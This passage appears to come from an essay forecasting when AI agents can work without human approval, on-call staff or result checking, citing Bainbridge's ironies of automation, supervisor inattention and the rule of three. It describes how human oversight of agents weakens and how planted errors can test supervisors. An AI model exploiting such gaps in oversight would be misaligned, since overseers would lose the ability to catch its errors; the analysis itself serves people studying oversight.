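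The telephone exchanges fit this argument well, since AT&T needed new billing methods and directories before it could do without operators. The strongest objection is that software agents use tools offices already have, so a company can adopt a coding agent in an afternoon. Agents may also do some of the work of adoption, such as connecting old databases or writing instructions.

The evidence from 2026 supports each side on a different point. The rapid growth in METR's time horizons and the doubling of OpenAI's success rate show that AI ability is improving faster than "decades" suggests, at least inside companies that build AI. But all six models failed to meet an employee's standard, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between a high test score and a usable worker. Newsroom America reports that when METR published its update, Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was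 not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

The two sides also differ over the role of people. Lifland and colleagues ask when a company would do better without human researchers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies and regulators to keep people in control even if the AI is very capable. OpenAI's plan has elements of both, because the company aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028 but describes a system that works "under human supervision".

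### Why rare interventions can be poor ones

People who remain on call but rarely have anything to do may get worse at helping. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about the operators of industrial plants. Designers automate the easy parts of a job and leave the operator the parts they could not work out how to automate. The operator then loses the practice that made those parts manageable. Bainbridge also cited research showing that even a motivated person cannot watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need a person, may need the greatest investment in training.

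Under the worked forecast, a developer would lose nearly all practice at stepping in. Someone who runs five sessions a day at 3.3 interventions each steps in about 16 times a day. At one intervention per 1,000 sessions, the same person would step in once every 200 working days. After a gap that long, the developer may not remember how the program works, especially if the agent wrote most of it.

Pooling requests solves part of this problem. A central team that handles rare requests from many customers gets constant practice, as the keyers in Salt Lake City do. But a keyer needs only the picture of an envelope, whereas someone rescuing a week-long software project needs to know what the customer wanted and what the agent has already tried.

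Inattention can also lower the intervention rate even when the agent has not improved. Suppose an agent makes ten errors in every 1,000 sessions and its supervisor at first notices all of them. If the supervisor gets bored and starts noticing only two, the rate falls from ten per 1,000 to two, and eight errors stay in the work. A company can detect this by planting known errors and counting how many its supervisors find.

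### The rule of three

A long run without failures can also look safer than it is. If an agent's true failure rate were above about 3/n, it would have less than a 5% chance of completing n sessions without a failure. Such a run does not rule out any lower failure rate. The same arithmetic, called the rule of three, limited the yearly chance of human fallback ending.

| Sessions without a failure | Failure rate still possible |
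|---|---|
| 30 | 1 in 10 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

An agent that has finished 30 jobs perfectly could still fail on one job in ten, even though a developer who watched those jobs may feel ready to stop checking.

Large companies can collect 3,000 sessions in hours, but a record of no failures is meaningful only if someone has checked each result. At ten minutes per session, checking 3,000 would take 500 hours. Checking three million would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 people working for a year, and a new model might replace the old one before they finished.

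The rule also assumes that the sessions are independent and resemble future work. Three thousand edits to the same website are much weaker evidence about a payments system than 3,000 varied jobs. A model update changes the agent, so strictly the count should start again. Testers can carry over some evidence from the previous version, but only as far as the two versions fail in similar ways.

### Forecasts for the three meanings of "unsupervised"

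Working without human approval of each step is the easiest condition to meet, and many coding sessions already meet it. Agents will probably do most coding and much routine office work this way by the end of 2027, because mistakes are usually easy to undo and software can screen far more actions than people can. Approval will last longest for payments, messages to customers and other irreversible actions.

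Agents that run with nobody on call will come later, and the date depends on how long a stuck job can wait. For routine coding that can wait until morning, one correction per ten sessions may be good enough. At the halving times of Claude Code and Fin, agents would reach that rate between 2028 and 2033, with about 2030 a reasonable central estimate. Where a stuck agent would leave a customer waiting or stop a business, one correction per 1,000 sessions is a more suitable standard, which agents would reach between 2031 and 2042 at the same halving times. No earlier product in the record has been shown to work without people on call, so dates near the end of that range, or after it, deserve more weight than the fast trend alone suggests. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, both ranges are too late.

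People will stop checking agents' results much sooner for some kinds of work than for others. They already accept some low-stakes output unread, such as a script for sorting holiday photographs, and this will become more common as agents improve. For code that moves money or controls equipment, a company might want no more than one serious undetected error per million jobs. If the rate today were one in 100, it would have to halve 13.3 times to reach that standard, which would take about six years at Claude Code's pace and 19 at Fin's. Proving that an agent met the standard would take about three million checked jobs without a serious error. For such work, people will probably still check at least a sample of the results in 2035, even if the agents have run for years with nobody on call.
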